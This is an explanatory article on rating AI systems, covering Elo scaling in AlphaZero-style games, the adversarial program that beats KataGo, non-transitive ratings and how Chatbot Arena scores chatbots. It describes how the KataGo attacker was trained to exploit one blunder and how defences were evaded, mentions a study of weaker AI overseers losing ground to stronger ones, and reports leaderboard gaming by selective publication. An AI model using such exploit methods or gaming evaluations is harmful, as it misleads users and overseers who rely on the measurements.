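A program can also use compute while it plays, by searching more positions before each move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute allowed Jones to cut the search by a factor of about 15 with no loss of rating, until no search remained. According to Jones, search substitutes so well for training because it has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 2,130 points lower when it played without search.

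### Do other games give the same slope?

Later work also found a straight line, but with a different slope. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five stones on a board with rotating quarters. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the programs came close to perfect play.

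Neumann and Gros express the slope as an exponent. If the rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute, Bradley–Terry strength grows as compute to the power c/400. The exponent was 0.55 for both of their games and about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data.

| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold compute | about 500 | about 220 |
| Chance of winning with double the compute | 70% | 59% |

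Neumann and Gros don't know the reason for the difference. It could be the games themselves, or that Jones varied the depth of the networks while they kept it fixed. Either way, a rule such as "double the compute wins two games in three" describes one game and one training method.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the work to checkers and Oware, a traditional African game of sowing and capturing seeds, and finds that the power law holds only partially in some of the games. Where larger networks stopped improving, endgame positions were unusually common in the data. The larger networks got better at those positions but worse at early ones, which mattered more.

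### The program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and was the strongest one available to the public in 2022. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo had. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough to be much stronger than any human. By the Elo formula, that score puts the attacker about 620 points above KataGo.

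Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily. It plays poor Go but can lead KataGo into one particular blunder that makes it lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo easily beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker easily beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can fit all three results. The attacker's rating would depend almost entirely on the pool of opponents. It would rank first among copies of KataGo and near the bottom at a Go club.

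Extra search normally raises a Go program's rating, but it only partly protected KataGo against the attacker. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the attacker's method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free moves. Other people have used the method to beat several other leading programs.

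Defences stopped known attacks, but further training produced attackers that could beat them. Wang and colleagues had first found an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early. After they added a simple rule to block it, that attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained the ring-capturing attacker against the repaired program. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. By May 2023, the ring-capturing attacker won none of 50 games against a new version, even when KataGo searched very little. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching deeply. The attacker needed more compute for each gain than before, so Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training might eventually make attacks require too much compute to be practical.

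KataGo's rating accurately reflected the games it was based on. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses. A rating averages over the opponents a program has played, so it can't predict results against someone who has studied that program for flaws.

### When one number is not enough

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings can't capture non-transitive results like these, and in rock, paper, scissors they predict the winner no better than a coin toss.

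Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that when programs beat one another in a circle, the choice of opponents can also distort the ratings. Suppose a tournament has one rock, one paper and two scissors, and the two scissors split their games. Rock beats both scissors, so the Bradley–Terry fit rates it 92 points above scissors and 183 above paper. The formula then predicts that rock will score 74% against paper, even though rock always loses to paper. A developer could similarly raise a program's rating by entering more copies of an opponent it beats.

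Balduzzi and colleagues also give the exact condition for Elo to work. For any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. The condition failed for three programs in DeepMind's 2016 data, the commercial program Zen and two AlphaGo variants. One variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

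Their proposed alternative, multidimensional Elo, gives each player a rating r and a pair of extra numbers, a and b:

`P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j)`

Here σ is the logistic curve. The extra term can favour rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock all at once. If the (a, b) points for the three choices are spaced evenly around a circle, the term is positive for each choice against its neighbour in one direction and negative against its neighbour in the other.

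| Pairing | Actual score | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network v policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the new method gets all three right. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the full data covered only eight programs and the new method uses three numbers for each instead of one. The extra numbers also make it impossible to rank all the programs in a single order, which is what people usually want from a rating.

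Balduzzi and colleagues propose a different method, Nash averaging, to address the problem of copies. It scores each player against the mixture of opponents that is hardest to beat, rather than against all opponents equally. Identical copies share one opponent's weight in that mixture, so adding more of them doesn't change the ratings.

How much this matters depends on how common circles are. Researchers consider chess, shogi and Go mostly transitive, while the video game StarCraft II has clear circles (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, 2022). In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and other colleagues argued that real games resemble a spinning top, with many circles among middling players and few among the strongest. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in chess under several measures of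 strength.

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can fail even when no players beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B in 60 games out of 100 and C in 60 out of 100, while B beats C in 90 out of 100. A is the best player head to head, but B has 130 total wins to A's 120, so Elo rates B higher and predicts that B will beat A. Their method, which gives each player two numbers, ranks such players correctly and predicted results in real games better than Elo.

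I think the attack on KataGo is compatible with the spinning top, even though KataGo is one of the strongest players in the world. The spinning top describes players who are all trying to play well against everybody, and among them a single number for each player predicts results well. The attacker came from a deliberate search for one opponent's flaws, and a high rating offers little protection against that.

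### Oversight games

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings to study oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. It treats oversight as a game between the two and relates each model's rating in that game to its general rating. Like Jones's curve for Hex, the fitted curve is flat for models too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line, then flattens when further gains in general ability no longer help. The overseer becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in general ratings widens.

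## Chatbot Arena: ratings from human votes

Chatbot Arena asks users to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer, because no rules determine the winner as they do in chess and Go. For example, someone who wants advice about a cover letter chooses the advice they prefer. The research group LMSYS opened the site in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site turns users' choices into ratings.

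### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt on any subject. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models and then votes for model A, model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. It discards conversations that mention a model or its developer by name, because those votes may not be blind.

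Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It then converts the resulting strength estimates to the chess scale. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that the scale was anchored by setting Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, at 1114.

Chatbot Arena shows closely matched pairs of models more often because their order is the least certain. This wouldn't distort the scores if voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but when some results are non-transitive, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair met. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote in inverse proportion to the probability that the site picks that pair. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each vote on it gets a quarter of the weight, and the scores come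 out as if all pairs had met equally often. The weighting can't correct for which models are on the site, so ten near-copies of one model still count as ten opponents.

Each score has a confidence interval, calculated by a method that works in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right. A model's rank is one plus the number of clearly better models, meaning those whose intervals lie entirely above its own. This is how the rule applies to the top of the leaderboard for 23–29 November 2026, as given in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

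| Model | Developer | Score | Place by score | Rank allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ± 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 5 | 3 |

Carbon's 7-point lead over second-placed Argon gives it an expected score of 51.0% against that model. The gap at the top was smaller in early September, when IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, an expected score of 50.3% for the leader. In the November list, the leader's expected score is only 54% against the tenth model and 56% against the thirtieth.

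### What the voters can tell apart

The site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024 and more than 3.5 million by September 2025, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. The project became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in 2026. It now sells evaluations to businesses, including developers whose models it ranks.

Chatbot Arena also runs separate leaderboards for particular kinds of work. On the web development board, the first model is 185 points above the thirtieth, which gives it an expected score of 74% against that model. The corresponding gap on the general board is 45 points. The boards are separate rating pools, so only the gaps within each can be compared. Voters evidently find it much easier to choose between the best models' websites than between their everyday answers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the web development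 board but is eighth on the general one.

Chiang and colleagues saw the same effect in 2024 when they compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Under the Elo formula, those results correspond to rating gaps of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough figures, but the difference is large enough to show that an Arena score depends heavily on what visitors ask.

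Careless voting also narrows the rating gaps between models. The researchers had graduate students rejudge a sample of earlier comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Ordinary voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81% of cases, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. Those rates correspond to a gap of about 250 points for the voters and 330 to 370 for the students. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters overlooking factual errors.

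### Style control

Voters may also reward answers for being long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

`P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)`

Here σ is the logistic curve and θ is a model's strength. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each β measures how strongly one of these differences sways voters, and it is the same for every model. The fit can separate style from strength because a model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some comparisons and shorter in others. The fitted θs predict how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting.

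Length mattered far more than the other three features. With style control on, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked among the leaders, fell below most of the larger ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up, and on difficult prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose into a tie for first.

The correction can go too far. A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more, and the regression then treats part of its quality as style. The correction can also fall short, because none of the four terms measures flattery, jokes or a confident tone.

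### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and advertised that its Maverick model had come second on Chatbot Arena. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that such selection was common. The researchers gathered records of about two million votes and sampled the site between January and March to see which unnamed models were taking part. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release, and Google had tested ten. Developers could try many variants, publish the best score and never disclose the others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper.

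Publishing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's strength, even if all the variants are identical. If each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of s, the highest of two scores is too high by 0.56s on average, the highest of ten by 1.54s, the highest of 27 by 2.0s and the highest of 50 by 2.25s.

If a variant has 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, and about a third of those votes are ties, the standard deviation s of its score is about 5 points. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 10 points too high, and the best of 50 about 11. Arena's reply to the paper also gives about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It correctly adds that the error fades as new votes arrive. If the published model collects another 27,000 votes, the original 3,000 make up a tenth of the total and the error falls to about one point.

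Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their figures come from a simulation in which the variants truly differ in strength. The paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 from ten in another. As Arena objects, the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and the researchers chose that amount.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small test on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selective publication, because a developer who may publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance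 alone would produce only occasionally.

The more lasting advantage comes from real differences between variants. New votes won't remove it, because Arena's voters prefer the chosen version. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other users, and a developer with 27 attempts can fit Arena voters' tastes more closely than a developer with one. Maverick fell 30 places, which is far too many to attribute to luck in a few thousand votes.

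### Data and removals

Every comparison also gives developers a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena countered that open models had 40.9%. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so most of this dispute is about definitions. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them. That explains the unequal shares, but those companies still benefit from the extra data.

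To see how useful the data could be, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively, a total gain of about 205 Elo points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

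Arena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show a gain of that size on the real leaderboard. That is fair, but ArenaHard rankings follow Arena's closely enough that some gain seems likely. It is harder to say whether that gain would be false. The model's MMLU score fell, which suggests that it didn't become more knowledgeable, but a multiple-choice test can't measure improvement in conversation.

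The last charge is that the site retires many models without announcing it. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The rate was 80% for proprietary models and 88–89% for open ones. Retiring models can distort the ratings because the questions visitors ask change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian can't gain rating points from this change, and its old results still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

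Arena rejected the claim of a secret policy, pointing out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. But it announced that it would mark retired models and state explicitly that developers may test more than one variant. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would treat the published score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. These changes address luck and some of the secrecy, but they don't include the two reforms that Singh and colleagues most wanted, a strict limit on private variants and the publication of every score. Arena now also records new models and changes to its scoring in a public log, the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

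### Two votes out of 57,477

A confidence interval allows for random error across all the votes. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

Removing just two votes from a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved the November 2023 version of GPT-4 above the January 2024 version. In those two votes, the November version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence on the rankings, just as they change an Elo rating the most.

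For a model with several thousand votes, one upset shifts the score by a fraction of a point, so two upsets can only reverse the order of models that were nearly tied. The researchers also found that 17 games out of 109,892 decided which basketball team ranked first in their NBA data. The Arena result is a good reason to ignore a lead of one or two points, but it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 100.

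First place was much more secure on MT-bench, which uses 80 questions and expert judges. Changing the leader there required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the careful questions and judging, but the comparison also covered only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make first place more secure.

Dishonest votes are a more serious danger because an attacker can add as many as the site fails to catch. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection because an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers.

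### Rising standards

Arena scores compare models with each other, so they can rise without people becoming more satisfied. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only comparisons between fixed model versions, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

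Fourteen pairs of models were compared often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across all the fixed pairs, it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was nearly as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. The same voters also became harsher over time, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. The most likely explanation is that using better models had raised people's expectations, although the data don't record which other AI systems each voter had used.

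Preferences between the models were steadier. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend up or down. This is reassuring for the rankings, but rising standards can still change the gaps between ratings. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when calculating ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes. If 65% of all votes are decisive, its expected score is 61%, a lead of 76 points. If voters become pickier and only 50% are decisive, the lead shrinks to 58 points, although neither the models nor people's preferences between them have changed.

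The study also estimates progress over the whole period. A model drawn at random from the August 2024 comparisons would have an expected score of 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 comparisons, equivalent to a lead of about 220 points. The average rating rose slightly more, by 245 points. The figures differ because the 78% is an average over many pairings, and extra rating points add little to the expected score in the most lopsided ones.

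The 220 points measure how much more Arena's voters would prefer the typical model on the site in 2024 to the typical one in 2023. Part of the gain comes from the site retiring weak models, so the figure doesn't measure the improvement in the best model. The 78% is an estimate, because no model took part in both months. It depends on chains of comparisons through models that stayed on the site for a long time, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Over the same period, the share of all votes that rejected both answers rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.
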